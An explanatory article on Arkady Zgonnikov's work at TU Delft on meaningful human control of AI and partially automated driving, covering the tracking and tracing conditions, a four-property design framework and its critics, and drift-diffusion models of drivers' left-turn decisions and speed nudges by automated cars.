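# Arkady Zgonnikov on meaningful human control of AI and automated driving

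## Zgonnikov's background, the AiTech programme and the idea of meaningful human control

Arkady Zgonnikov is a cognitive scientist at Delft University of Technology (TU Delft) in the Netherlands. He builds mathematical models of how drivers make decisions, and he studies how people can keep control of automated systems, especially cars. His work on control is guided by the idea of meaningful human control, the principle that humans should keep control of, and moral responsibility for, what an automated system does. Nearly all of his publications have several authors, most of them Delft colleagues from engineering, computer science, philosophy and transport research.

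### Career and aims

Before turning to questions of responsibility, Zgonnikov took a master's degree in applied mathematics at Saint Petersburg State University in 2009. From 2011 to 2014 he did a doctorate at the University of Aizu in Japan on how people control things by hand. The tasks he modelled included virtual balancing, car following and steering, according to *Cognitive modeling of decision making in human drivers*, slides by Zgonnikov, Abbink and Markkula from his first period in Delft. He focused on intermittent control. For example, someone balancing a stick on a fingertip lets it drift a little and then corrects it with a short movement, rather than correcting it all the time.

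His next two posts were about decision-making. In 2015 he joined the psychology department of the National University of Ireland Galway to study how a choice unfolds while a person is responding. In 2017 he returned to Aizu to study how decisions and movements influence each other. He moved to Delft in June 2019 as a postdoctoral researcher on AiTech, a university programme on human control of artificial intelligence. In November 2020 he became a tenure-track assistant professor in Delft's Department of Cognitive Robotics, working on human-robot interaction. His university profile, TU Delft's *Dr. A. (Arkady) Zgonnikov*, lists this post. He was still in the department in May 2026, when *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control over Partially Automated Driving* (George, Suryana and colleagues, 2026) listed him there and at Delft's Centre for Meaningful Human Control.

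On the profile, Zgonnikov says his overarching goal is to find ways of giving machines a high degree of autonomy while they still "remain under meaningful human control". He draws on cognitive psychology and neuroscience because he believes their theories and models will help engineers build systems that respond to human reasons and intentions.

In the slides, Zgonnikov and colleagues argue that a car that has to deal with people needs some model of them, and they complain that engineers choose these models for computational convenience. The usual models treat a human as a moving obstacle, an on-off switch, or someone who maximises one fixed utility function (a score for how good each outcome is), and engineers do not check them against what drivers actually do. In a stronger claim, labelled a "hot take", Zgonnikov and colleagues say that when the stakes are high and time is short, an AI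 system can correctly interpret a person's actions and identify the reasons behind them only if it has an adequate mental model of that person. For example, a driver who creeps forward at a junction may be about to go or may just want a better view, and a car that cannot tell which cannot respond to what the driver wants. The argument is plausible, but the slides show only that a cognitive model can reproduce drivers' left-turn decisions, not that a car equipped with such a model stays under better human control.

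### AiTech and the Centre for Meaningful Human Control

TU Delft launched AiTech in 2018. Its founders were Inald Lagendijk, a computer scientist, and Jeroen van den Hoven, a philosopher who works on the ethics of information technology. The two had asked colleagues across the campus about the AI in their projects, and found plenty of enthusiasm but few people who were sure how their systems worked or what an error in the input would do. In TU Delft's *Human control of artificial intelligence*, Lagendijk complained that institutions issue codes of behaviour for AI but pay little attention to how research, design and engineering could achieve what the codes demand.

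The programme had €2 million, half from the university's executive board and half from the four participating faculties: computer science and electrical engineering; mechanical engineering; industrial design; and technology, policy and management, which includes Delft's philosophers. The money was to pay for eight postdocs over two years. Each applicant had to propose a project that would raise awareness of human control, define and quantify criteria for what such control means in the case at hand, and end in a technical application. Meaningful human control is an idea from moral philosophy that is hard to quantify, and Zgonnikov was still working on quantifying it years later.

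AiTech's interests extended well beyond cars. The programme's own explainer, TU Delft's *What is meaningful human control?*, opens with examples of a hiring algorithm misjudging an applicant and taxi prices soaring while people flee a terrorist attack. Zgonnikov worked on traffic. He modelled how human drivers make decisions in simple encounters with other vehicles and asked how that knowledge could improve coordination between human drivers and automated cars.

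He also worked on the programme's main joint product, a paper meant to turn the philosophy into something engineers could use. David Abbink, a professor of haptic human-robot interaction and AiTech's scientific director, described its development in a TU Delft interview, *Ensuring that humans don't become a machine's moral crumple zone* (2023). Five postdocs from different fields met every week in open sessions they called "agora" meetings, and they first had to work hard to integrate one another's methods. The paper, *Meaningful human control* (Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues, 2021), took three years and proposes four properties that a system should have. The final version appeared in the 2023 volume of *AI and Ethics*, and Zgonnikov is one of its five joint first authors.

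The Centre for Meaningful Human Control grew out of this programme. It opened on 1 October 2024 with Abbink, Luciano Cavalcante Siebert and Zgonnikov as co-directors, according to TU Delft's *Launch of the Centre for Meaningful Human Control* (2024). The Centre combines the expertise of AiTech and of a parallel Dutch project on automated driving that ran from 2017 to 2021. AiTech brought academic disciplines together, and the Centre aims for a wider membership that connects academics with practitioners.

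### The responsibility gap

On 1 March 2019 Jeremy Banner, aged 50, was driving his Tesla Model 3 along a county road in Florida. Ten seconds after he switched on Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, a truck with a semi-trailer turned onto the road ahead of him from a side road. The car went under the trailer at full speed and Banner died.

Tesla holds that the driver is always responsible. That is fair only if the driver had a realistic chance to brake. If he had none, the company's engineers can still reply that the instructions told him to keep watching the road. This can leave a responsibility gap, in which a system has caused harm and no person can properly be held responsible for it. The term goes back to a 2004 article by the philosopher Andreas Matthias.

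People may assign plenty of blame even when there is a gap in this sense. In the interview, Abbink described Delft simulation studies in which people held the driver responsible even when they knew that no driver could reasonably have prevented the crash. He warned that humans risk becoming a "moral crumple zone", meaning that the user, like the front of a car in a collision, takes the impact of whatever the system cannot handle.

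### From autonomous weapons to tracking and tracing

Meaningful human control, the idea that is supposed to close the gap, came from arms control. Once activated, an autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Abbink, Amoroso and colleagues (2024), in *Introduction to meaningful human control of artificially intelligent systems*, credit the British non-governmental organisation Article 36 with bringing the phrase to prominence in policy papers circulated from 2013 onwards. Article 36 wanted international law to require such control over every individual attack. The campaigners held that a soldier who presses a fire button whenever a computer prompts him, with no grasp of what he is shooting at, has some control but not meaningful control.

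Many states welcomed the phrase more readily than they had the call for an outright ban. It left room for some autonomy in weapons, was easy to follow without technical training, and let diplomats avoid the old dispute over what "autonomy" means. But it was also very vague. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, objected that policy-makers and designers had no detailed theory of meaningful human control, and so could not tell which laws or design rules followed from it.

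The two Delft philosophers, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, took their theory from the debate on free will. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza had argued in 1998 that a person is morally responsible for an action when the mechanism that produced it responds to reasons and is the person's own. An agoraphobe who sees someone outside in need of help recognises a reason to leave the house but cannot act on it. A brainwashed person does act on reasons, but they are someone else's. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treated the machine as part of the mechanism through which people act, and applied both requirements to the people and the machine together.

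Responsiveness to reasons became the tracking condition, which requires a system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant humans. The word "tracking" comes from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. For Nozick, a belief counts as knowledge only if it follows the facts, so that the person would hold it if it were true and would not if it were false. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven compare this with the mercury in a thermometer, which follows the temperature of the room in a lawlike way. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues add that the mercury should not move if the humidity changes while the temperature stays constant, because it tracks only temperature.

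A system's behaviour has to vary with the right things and not with irrelevant ones, and good results alone do not prove that it does. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite an image classifier that told wolves from huskies without error until researchers found that it was relying on the snow in the background of most of the wolf pictures. It would have classified a husky in snow as a wolf. A car could likewise behave as its driver wishes for months, but for unrelated reasons, and this would become apparent only when those reasons led it to do something the driver did not want.

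Ownership became the tracing condition, which requires that a system's behaviour be traceable to at least one human with a proper moral and technical understanding of it. A drunk driver, for example, is in no state to choose well when a crash happens but is still responsible, because the crash traces back to an earlier decision to drink. A machine's behaviour may trace back to a designer, an operator or a user. That person must understand what the system can do and what effects it may have, and must also recognise that others may rightly hold him or her accountable for those effects.

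The same person must understand both what the system can do and their own responsibility for its use. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know a weapon's limits well but assume that its use is the commanders' responsibility, and commanders who accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Although everyone involved means well, no one satisfies the tracing condition. The example applies almost unchanged to a car's engineers and its driver.

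Meeting both conditions ensures that someone can answer for the outcome, but the outcome may still be unacceptable. For example, a commander who knowingly uses a crude weapon for an unlawful attack has it under meaningful human control, and is plainly guilty for that reason.

### Why partial automation is a hard case

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven chose automated driving as their first example outside the military. Most driving automation on sale today is partial, which the standards body SAE International calls Level 2. The car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must supervise it all the time and remains responsible. Tesla stressed the need for supervision in a notice to customers testing its Full Self-Driving Beta software, warning that the software "may do the wrong thing at the worst time". *Meaningful human control of partially automated driving systems*, by Suryana, Nordhoff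 and colleagues (2025), reproduces the notice.

The driver therefore has little to do but wait for an unknown kind of failure at an unknown moment, and people are bad at this. Suryana and colleagues cite earlier research in which Tesla drivers, after long use of reliable automation, began to watch the road as passengers do, and some fell asleep at the wheel. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this pattern in 1983 as one of the "ironies of automation": the better the machine performs, the less practised and attentive the person who must take over becomes.

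Automation also affects how responsible drivers feel. George and colleagues review evidence that the sense of agency, the feeling of causing an action oneself, declines as automation increases, and that people who do not feel they caused something are less likely to accept moral responsibility for it. This bears directly on the tracing condition, which requires a person who knows that the car's behaviour will be attributed to them.

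Campaigners against autonomous weapons feared that humans would no longer be involved in the decision. In a partially automated car, the human is still in the driver's seat, with hands near the wheel and under legal scrutiny, but may still lack meaningful control. Time pressure makes the problem worse, because a commander can meet the tracing condition hours before an attack by studying the weapon and the terrain, whereas a driver may have only a second or two to notice an error, understand it and steer.

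Simeon Calvert, a transport researcher, and Zgonnikov asked eleven experts from universities, applied research, industry and government about the problem, and reported the discussion in *A lack of meaningful human control for automated vehicles* (2025). The participants agreed that drivers often lack meaningful control at Level 2 and at Level 3, where the car drives itself under certain conditions but may still require the driver to take over. They saw mismatches between the demands of the task, drivers' abilities and drivers' understanding of the system; some drivers do not know which mode the car is in. These judgements are consistent with the research on supervision, but they come from a small invited group, and Calvert and Zgonnikov note that they do not necessarily share all of them.

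The two conditions give only limited help to an engineer who wants to build a better car. A car on a public road has to deal with many people's reasons at once, whereas a thermometer tracks a single quantity that anyone can measure. For example, a driver who is late may be stuck behind a cyclist on a road with a solid centre line. The driver wants to pass, the traffic code forbids crossing the line, and the cyclist wants room. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that an automated car should obey all the traffic rules and some of the unwritten conventions of the road, but possibly not one driver's idiosyncratic reading of them. They do not say which conventions, and they leave it to others to set a reasonable threshold for how reliably a system must respond.

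Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues list further questions of this sort, which they try to answer with their four properties. How can a designer determine who the relevant human is in a given situation? How could software recognise a moral reason, and does every AI system need some moral sensitivity of its own? The tracing condition also requires someone to have a proper understanding of the car, and in partial automation that person is usually supposed to be the driver. The condition does not specify whether the car should detect when its driver lacks that understanding, or whether rules about who may use such a car, and after what training, should guarantee it in advance.

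## The four properties of a system under meaningful human control

Critics objected that meaningful human control gave designers nothing concrete to work with, and Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues tried to make the concept more concrete in a 2023 paper. Its thirteen authors, including Zgonnikov, come from engineering, computer science, philosophy, ethnography and design. The paper is conceptual and reports no experiment.

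The group used what design theorists call abductive thinking, which means reasoning back from a desired result to something that could produce it. They knew the value they wanted, meaningful human control, and took the tracking and tracing conditions as the principle that would deliver it, but they still needed a design. They brainstormed features that might help a system meet the two conditions, sorted the ideas into themes and condensed the themes into four properties. This is a reasonable way to find candidate properties, but it cannot establish that the list is complete or that people control a system better when it has these properties.

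The properties belong to what the authors call a human-AI system, meaning the algorithms together with the people who interact with them. The rules, training and organisation around them matter too, so a car's software cannot have the properties by itself.

### The automated car and the hiring system

The paper uses two invented cases throughout. In one, a car keeps its lane, adjusts its speed, detects objects and deals with pedestrians and other traffic. It can normally complete a whole trip without help, which the manufacturer stresses in its advertising. The driver may take both hands off the wheel but must supervise constantly and take over when the car alerts them with a visual message and a loud sound. The car does not check whether the driver is paying attention. The authors call it "conditionally automated", a label normally used for SAE Level 3, but because the driver must supervise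 constantly, their role is the same as under partial automation.

In the other case, job applicants record video answers to an employer's questions. An algorithm scores the applicants by relating their facial expressions, choice of words and tone of voice to traits such as creativity and conscientiousness. It was trained on interviews with the employer's current staff and on their annual reviews. The employer sets a pass mark, and the software lists the applicants who go through. Applicants never see their scores, and nobody gets an explanation of them. The employer wants to save on screening staff and hopes that software will discriminate less than people do, but software trained on data about current staff may well give higher scores to applicants who resemble them.

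The cases differ most in time, since an employer, unlike a driver, has days to reconsider a decision.

### An explicit moral operational design domain

Engineers already define an operational design domain for an automated vehicle, which is the set of conditions in which they intend the automation to work, such as certain kinds of road, weather and pedestrian behaviour. The human driver is responsible outside those conditions. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues object that developers think about this domain in technical terms and mostly try to widen it. They propose a moral operational design domain (moral ODD), the set of situations in which a system can work and morally ought to work. They give the example of a hammer, which can injure a person but ought only to drive nails. A system has this property if its moral ODD is explicitly defined and the AI stays within it.

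For the car, the moral reasons include preventing crashes, shortening journeys and giving older people more independence. In hiring, the employer may want less discrimination and a larger pool of applicants, while applicants may care about controlling how they present themselves. These reasons can conflict, so the authors want designers to consult the people concerned. They suggest starting with a formal model of the environment and its elements, then adding the moral considerations through case reviews, interviews and workshops.

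An explicit domain helps meet the tracing condition because it shows users and developers what they are answerable for. Keeping the system inside that domain helps meet the tracking condition because the machine then acts only where people judge its use appropriate. Engineers can enforce physical limits with methods from aviation and robotics, such as geofencing, which keeps a vehicle out of marked areas, and flight envelope protection, which stops a pilot's commands from taking an aircraft beyond its operating limits.

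Moral limits are harder to enforce. Developers could try to guarantee that the probability of a harmful outcome will stay below a chosen level, but the authors doubt such guarantees would hold in real use. People disagree about morals, and many moral considerations are hard to measure, so these limits will stay unclear. The authors conclude that humans, not the AI, must decide when the system may leave its domain. Humans may also decide that AI should not be used at all in some settings.

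An employer can tolerate an unclear boundary because there is time to discuss doubtful cases, but a driver often cannot. If the designers have not settled whether the car may cross a solid line to pass a cyclist, the driver has to decide in moving traffic.

### Compatible representations

The second property is that the human and the machine have appropriate and mutually compatible representations of the task, their surroundings and each other. In humans, psychologists call these representations mental models. If a driver believes that the car is in control while the car's software assigns control to the driver, neither is controlling the car. The property mainly supports the tracking condition, since a system can hardly respond to reasons that it does not represent. The authors therefore want the representations to include the reasons set out in the moral ODD, and to change when those reasons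 change.

Designers have to decide how much detail the system needs. A car may need only a pedestrian's position and path, or it may also need the pedestrian's height, age and intentions. In hiring, competence is the difficult concept. Applicants and employers may mean different things by "teamwork" or "creativity", software may represent these terms differently again, and their meanings shift from job to job. The paper recommends coactive design, a method for working out what the human and the machine must each be able to observe and predict about the other. Training and clearer displays can improve the human's understanding of the machine.

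Any car that plans its way around people makes assumptions about how they behave, even if only that a pedestrian will keep walking at the same speed. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues insist that developers validate these assumptions, and suggest building theoretically grounded, empirically tested models of human behaviour into the software that plans the machine's actions. Zgonnikov's own research aims to produce such models. His studies of how drivers decide whether to turn left matter for human control because a car that wrongly predicts what a driver is about to do will respond to the wrong thing.

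The authors also consider inverse reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm observes behaviour and infers the goals that would explain it. Its weakness is that human planning departs from rationality in systematic ways. Suppose a driver turns in front of a fast car because she has misjudged its speed. An algorithm that assumes she is rational may conclude that she likes risk. A validated model of how drivers perceive and decide could help distinguish such a mistake from a preference for risk. But a model that predicts her turn may not represent her reasons for turning, or whether those reasons carry any moral weight, so such models can give a system only part of this property.

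### Ability, authority and responsibility

Under the third property, people must be in a position to act on their responsibility, so that they are more than convenient targets for blame. The authors take their rule from earlier work by Flemisch and colleagues on human-machine systems:

ability ≥ authority ≥ responsibility

Nobody should have authority over a task they cannot perform, or responsibility for a task over which they have no authority. Ability includes skill, information, tools and time. Drivers are less able to control a car that has no steering wheel or that warns them only at the last second. Authority is the degree of control someone is allowed to exercise. In this framework, only humans can bear responsibility, so the ability and authority of the whole system must be traceable to responsible engineers, managers, operators or users.

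The driver in their scenario shows how the ordering can break. She may brake, steer or take over whenever she likes, and she is responsible for the result. After forty quiet minutes, she has stopped watching the road. Her authority and responsibility are unchanged, but she no longer knows what is in front of the car and could not steer it well if she grabbed the wheel, so her ability has fallen below her authority. A more prominent override button would not help, because she already has enough authority. The car does not monitor her and so would not detect the change, which is a serious defect by their own standard.

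A manager with the final say over appointments can end up in the same position by approving the software's recommendations without assessing the candidates. Similarly, an employer who sees the assessments only after the selection is over has no control over it.

One sentence in the paper's practical advice reverses the ordering, so that authority should not be smaller than ability. Taken literally, this would require designers to give a machine control over everything it can do. The sentence contradicts the explanation before it and is almost certainly a slip, but it could mislead an engineer who skips straight to the advice.

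To keep people able to control a system, Zgonnikov and his co-authors suggest using human factors research to estimate realistically what people can do. They also want developers to study how an AI behaves in context as well as how it scores on benchmarks, and to detect when real conditions have drifted from its training data. When a driver's attention lapses, the car can draw it back or move to a safe fallback state. They also see promise in shared control, where human and machine perform the task together, because it keeps the person engaged and able to adapt quickly. But assistance can also make people behave worse, for example when drivers with steering support start to speed.

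The paper does not assign this property to a single condition, and the property plausibly serves both. A driver's ability to intervene makes the car more responsive to human reasons, and without that ability the driver is the wrong person to trace the car's behavior to under the tracing condition.

### Forward and backward links

The fourth property requires explicit links between the machine's actions and the decisions of people who are aware of their moral responsibility. Without these links, investigators may be unable to establish whose decision produced an outcome, even with a clear domain, compatible representations and a capable driver. The property serves the tracing condition, but the authors acknowledge that it may be more demanding than the original version of that condition, because they want others to be able to inspect the links.

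The forward link runs from a person to the machine. Anyone who makes a decision with moral implications when designing, deploying or using the system should be aware of their responsibility at the time, even if an algorithm carries the decision out. The backward link runs from an outcome to the people behind it, so others can readily identify the human decisions that led to it. After a crash like Jeremy Banner's, the backward link would have to include not only the driver but also whoever allowed the system to operate on roads where trucks can pull out from the side.

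The authors want organisations to record all relevant decisions about design, use and policy. They suggest a values hierarchy, a diagram that breaks a broad value into norms for the specific case and then into technical requirements, so that each design choice has a stated moral reason. Explanations can support the forward link during use. If the car detects an accident and pulls over, it should remind the driver of the duty to help any victims. The hiring software should explain a score by linking what the applicant did in the interview to what competence means in that job.

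The backward link is difficult to build because many people and devices contribute to any one outcome. Designers can also delegate moral tasks to a device without much thought. An example from sociology is the door closer, which shuts a door gently however rudely people barge through it. Researchers have begun to use information theory to calculate a human's causal contribution to an outcome, but the calculations still depend on simplifying assumptions.

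### How much control is enough

Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues consider the four properties necessary but not sufficient for meaningful human control. A system can have each property to a greater or lesser degree, but a system that completely lacks one is not under meaningful human control. More of any property should improve tracking or tracing. They do not present the properties as concrete design guidelines, because the right metrics and algorithms depend on the application. They also leave open how much control is enough, and expect designers to work this out in practice with the people affected.

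These qualifications make the test easy to pass. Only the complete absence of a property rules a system out, and a car with a page in the manual about suitable roads, a warning tone, a steering wheel and a data recorder has each property to some degree. The properties can help identify weaknesses in a design or show which of two designs is better, but they are not enough to certify either one. Researchers have since built questionnaires on the properties, but these also need a threshold for a passing score.

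In their review chapter *Human-controllable AI*, Liu and Xu (2025) still describe meaningful human control as more a philosophy than an actionable theory, though they cite the four-property paper only in passing. They propose basing the amount of human control on risk. AI may decide routine matters alone, people must supervise it in matters of moderate risk, and in high-risk work such as surgery it may only support a human who makes the final decision. This rule does not help much with driving, where partial automation already nominally gives the human the final decision.

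### Criticism and later frameworks

The call for an explicit moral ODD depends on designers being able to find out which reasons are relevant. Kuilman (2025), in *AI that Glitters is not Gold*, a Delft dissertation that Cavalcante Siebert co-supervised, considers this highly improbable, since no designer can know every relevant detail, value and stakeholder in advance. Kuilman's target is the tracking condition, but the objection also applies to the moral ODD, which can contain only the reasons that somebody thought of. Kuilman proposes letting people contest a system throughout its life, in a way that can change what the system treats as relevant. Kuilman also warns that widely used technology becomes entrenched as institutions and policies grow up around it. If so, the freedom to decide against using AI, which Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues want to preserve, may not last long after a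 system comes into general use.

Kuilman's objection to the tracing condition is at least as serious. Facts about who caused an outcome and who knew what cannot settle who is responsible, and Kuilman argues that tracing also needs normative conditions specifying who ought to answer. The hard case is a designer whose product invites a user to act in a certain way without forcing them to. A perfect backward link could show that an engineer permitted hands-free driving and that the driver then looked away, but not which of them should answer for the crash.

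In *Team Design Patterns for Meaningful Human Control in Responsible Military Artificial Intelligence*, Van Diggelen, Boshuijzen-van Burken and Abbass (2025) also try to specify what a person in control must know. They write that it remains unclear how to turn the idea of meaningful human control into verifiable requirements. They do not discuss the four properties, but team design patterns are one of the tools that Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues recommend for matching ability to authority. The paper describes five patterns and the mental state that the human needs in each. An operator who steers a drone in real time needs an accurate picture of its situation, and a team that shares the job needs such a picture collectively. Someone who gives instructions beforehand has to anticipate morally important situations. Someone who sets only a goal must also understand how the machine will pursue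 it. Van Diggelen and colleagues think the fifth pattern, in which humans and machines work as a team on the basis of justified trust, is not yet feasible.

One of their examples is a drone that photographs a village along a route planned to avoid sacred buildings. If it comes upon a funeral procession the planner did not foresee, the planner may have lost meaningful control, however carefully he wrote the instructions. This makes "ability" much more specific than in the 2023 paper. A driver supervising partial automation needs real-time awareness. Van Diggelen and colleagues also question whether responsibility can simply pass to the manufacturer when an operator cannot predict what a machine will do. They discuss a fictional swarm of assassination drones and argue that the manufacturer is too far from the event, and knows too little about it, to have made the moral decision.

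Zgonnikov's collaborator Simeon Calvert proposed the most ambitious later framework in *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (2025). He argues that competing interpretations have fragmented the concept and that existing frameworks are too specific to weapons or cars. He reviewed work on defence, driving and healthcare, compared five related concepts and derived nine principles. His paper does not cite the four properties, so it is a parallel attempt rather than a reply to them.

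Calvert's framework maps everyone who can influence an autonomous system. The machine and its user are at the centre, sometimes with a remote supervisor. Around them are designers, manufacturers, user training and the system's surroundings, and further out are regulators, government and society. For each party, an engineer asks what control it can exert and whether it has the knowledge and ability to do so. In Calvert's example of medical diagnosis, this would mean specifying whether the physician, the hospital or the supplier is ultimately responsible, and requiring a physician's approval before treatment.

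The framework adds redundancy and change after a system enters use, both of which the four properties treat only lightly. Calvert says the theory of meaningful human control leaves out redundancy, such as a remote supervisor who could step in when the driver and the automation are both failing. Once a system is in use, designers and regulators can improve control through software updates, training and new rules, while users and machines can learn from experience. Calvert expects experienced users to become better at exerting control, but the research on Tesla drivers who grew less watchful with experience gives reason to doubt this.

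Critics saw the breadth of meaningful human control as an obstacle to using it. Calvert regards that breadth as a strength and believes his framework solves the problem of applying the concept. That seems too generous, because he presents no data, and an engineer who follows the framework ends up with a diagram and a set of questions but no measure of control. Calvert also does not cover the technical design that would make a machine respond to human reasons. For a car in traffic, that design has to begin with an accurate account of how other drivers decide what to do.

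## Modelling drivers' left-turn decisions and how automated vehicles can influence them

A driver waiting to turn left must decide whether to turn before an oncoming car or wait for it to pass. Traffic researchers call this gap acceptance, and drivers face similar decisions when they overtake or merge. Most older models of gap acceptance predict only what the driver will choose. Zgonnikov and his colleagues have built models that also predict how long the choice takes. The four-property paper recommends using tested models of human behaviour like these in a car's planning software. They have also examined whether an automated car can change the driver's choice by briefly slowing down or speeding up.

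### The drift-diffusion model

These models are versions of the drift-diffusion model, which the psychologist Roger Ratcliff published in 1978. It treats a decision as a running score of evidence. In a left turn, a positive score favours going and a negative one favours staying. What the driver sees pushes the score up or down, and random noise jostles it along the way. If the score reaches an upper boundary, the driver decides to go, and if it reaches a lower boundary, the driver decides to stay. The change in the score x over a very short time dt is

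dx = v dt + σ dW

where v is the drift, the average push of the evidence, and σ dW is the noise. Because of the noise, the same driver may go on one occasion and stay on another when the gap is identical.

In the model, the distance between the boundaries represents caution, according to *Knowing When to Move* (Bontje, van Waveren and colleagues, 2026), a review of such models in traffic that Zgonnikov co-wrote. Setting the boundaries further apart makes decisions slower but more accurate. A starting score above or below zero represents an initial leaning towards one option. The model also adds a short "non-decision time" for seeing the car and moving the foot.

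A single process in the model produces both the choice and its timing, so researchers can test the model against both. In traffic, the gap and the time left to act both shrink while the driver is judging the gap, whereas in the usual laboratory task the evidence stays the same until the person responds.

### Sixteen drivers and 1,878 left turns

Zgonnikov, Abbink and Markkula adapted the model to these conditions in *Should I Stay or Should I Go?*, published online in 2022. Sixteen people drove through a virtual city in a simulator with a large screen, a steering wheel and pedals. They had to stop at every junction, and on left turns an oncoming car appeared the moment they stopped. This gave the researchers an exact starting time for each decision, which real traffic rarely provides.

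The car appeared 90, 120 or 150 m away and would arrive in 4, 5 or 6 seconds if it kept its current speed (its time-to-arrival, or TTA). The researchers varied the car's speed between 15 and 37.5 m/s to pair every distance with every TTA, which let them separate the effects of the two. They measured response time from the car's appearance until the driver pressed the accelerator.

Drivers went first in 47% of the 1,878 turns analysed, and did so more often when either the distance or the TTA was larger. When they went first, they took longer to start if the TTA was longer, but distance had no detectable effect on timing. The TTA effect is hard to explain with the standard model, in which a longer TTA is stronger evidence for going and should push the score to the Go boundary sooner.

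The researchers made two changes to the standard model. They let the drift follow the gap from moment to moment:

drift = α(TTA + βd − θ)

Here d is the distance to the car, β is the weight of distance relative to TTA, and θ is the critical gap. The evidence favours going when the gap is above θ and staying when it is below. The parameter α sets how strongly the gap affects the score; if α were zero, the decision would be random.

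They also let the boundaries move closer together as the car approached:

boundary = ±b₀ / (1 + e^(−k(TTA − τ)))

When TTA is well above τ, the boundary is close to its full height b₀. It falls to half that height when TTA equals τ and then towards zero, at a rate that depends on k. A driver therefore needs less evidence to decide as the time left to turn runs out, which is why the model produces slower Go decisions at longer TTAs.

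Zgonnikov and colleagues compared this model with two simpler ones that had constant boundaries, one with constant drift and one with changing drift. Both simpler models matched the drivers' choices as accurately as the full model, but neither reproduced the rise in response time with TTA. If the researchers had recorded only choices, they would have had no reason to prefer the more complex model.

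To check that the model had not overfitted the data, they fitted it to eight of the nine combinations of distance and TTA, predicted the ninth, and repeated this for each combination. The predictions still matched the average driver's choices and response times, though less closely than when the model was fitted to all nine. The response time prediction was worst for the car that started 150 m away with a TTA of 4 s, which was travelling at 135 km/h. This is a fair test of how the model handles new gaps, but it doesn't show how well the model predicts new drivers' decisions, because the same sixteen people supplied all the data.

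The main weakness of the experiment was that it timed only Go decisions, because a car that stays still gives no sign of when its driver decided to wait. The model also covers only the first decision, but in up to 15% of Go trials the driver may have started to move and then changed their mind.

### Nudging the driver

Most research on how automated cars should behave around people has dealt with situations where the person has right of way and the car must yield. Zgonnikov, Beckers and colleagues (2024), in *Nudging human drivers via implicit communication by automated vehicles*, asked what a car might do when it has right of way but it is unclear whether a waiting driver will turn in front of it. They proposed a nudge, in which the car briefly changes speed and then undoes the change. This might make the driver's behaviour more predictable while hardly altering the car's plans.

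Nineteen drivers aged 22 to 28 took part in a simulator experiment. At each junction, a truck blocked their view and then drove off, revealing an empty oncoming car 80 m away. The researchers had told them that this car was fully autonomous. It approached at 17.8 or 14.5 m/s, giving a time-to-arrival (TTA) of about 4.5 or 5.5 s, and after a quarter of a second it followed one of five speed profiles. Drivers pressed one button when they decided to stay, which recorded the timing missing from the earlier study, and another whenever the car's behaviour seemed "confusing, weird, or unintuitive".

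The experiment produced 3,800 decisions. The coefficients below compare each profile with a car that kept a constant speed; a positive coefficient means more Go decisions or more complaints.

| Oncoming car's speed | Effect on going | Effect on complaints |
|---|---|---|
| Rises by 8 m/s over 2 s (long acceleration) | −0.78 | −0.15, not significant |
| Rises by 4 m/s, then returns (acceleration nudge) | −0.13, not significant (p = 0.35) | 0.50, not significant |
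| Falls by 4 m/s, then returns (deceleration nudge) | 0.50 | 0.73 |
| Falls by 8 m/s over 2 s (long deceleration) | 1.50 | 3.42 |

The coefficients are in log-odds. For a driver with an even chance of going, a deceleration nudge would raise the probability to about 62%, and a long deceleration to about 82%. The nudge did not detectably change how long drivers took to decide. Long deceleration was the most effective way to get drivers to go, but it slowed their Go decisions by about a quarter of a second on average, mostly when the initial TTA was 5.5 s. It also drew by far the most complaints, mainly from drivers who had decided to stay.

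### A simpler model and a worked example

Zgonnikov and colleagues then tested eight versions of the drift-diffusion model on the nudging data. The versions differed in whether the boundary shrank, whether the score started with a bias, and whether the car's acceleration contributed to the drift separately from its effect on TTA. They compared the versions using the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which falls with a closer fit and rises with extra parameters, so a lower value is better.

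The best version had a constant boundary, no separate acceleration term and a starting bias towards going. Its BIC was 4610, against 5072 for the 2022 form of the model refitted to the new data. Nearly all the improvement came from the bias. Adding a shrinking boundary to this version raised its BIC to 4622, and adding acceleration instead raised it to 4620. A bias is plausible because drivers were instructed to turn left on every trial analysed, so going may have been their default.

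The shrinking boundary that had been essential in 2022 was therefore unnecessary in 2024. In the new data, Go decisions took longer at longer TTAs only under long deceleration, so a shrinking boundary had less to explain. Zgonnikov and colleagues suggest that the shorter starting distance may have changed how much time pressure drivers felt. They also think that measuring response times for Stay decisions made the boundary estimate more reliable. Neither suggestion has been tested directly, and they call for more research.

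The fitted values of the best version are α = 0.55, β = 0.005 and θ = 6.8, with boundaries at plus and minus 1.3. The score starts at about 0.87, which is 0.67 of the upper boundary, so it has to rise by only 0.43 to produce a Go decision but fall by 2.17 to produce a Stay decision.

Suppose that the car appears 80 m away at 17.8 m/s. The drift is then about −1.0, so the evidence favours staying from the outset, and the simulated driver goes only if noise carries the score across the short distance to the Go boundary. What happens after 1.25 s depends on the car:

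- At constant speed, it is 57.75 m away and its TTA is about 3.2 s. The drift is 0.55 × (3.2 + 0.3 − 6.8), or about −1.8.
- At the slowest point of a deceleration nudge, it is 59.75 m away and moving at 13.8 m/s. Its TTA is about 4.3 s and the drift is about −1.2.

The nudge has weakened the pull towards Stay, so the noise is more likely to produce a Go decision even though the evidence still does not favour going.

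One second later the car is back at its original speed, and its TTA is only about 0.2 s longer than if it had never slowed down. The TTA of 4.3 s at the slowest point was misleading because the car then sped up, so it was actually about 3.5 s away.

The acceleration nudge may have had so little effect partly because speeding up changes the TTA less than slowing down does. Slowing by 4 m/s adds about 1.1 s to the TTA at 1.25 s, while speeding up by 4 m/s removes only about 0.7 s.

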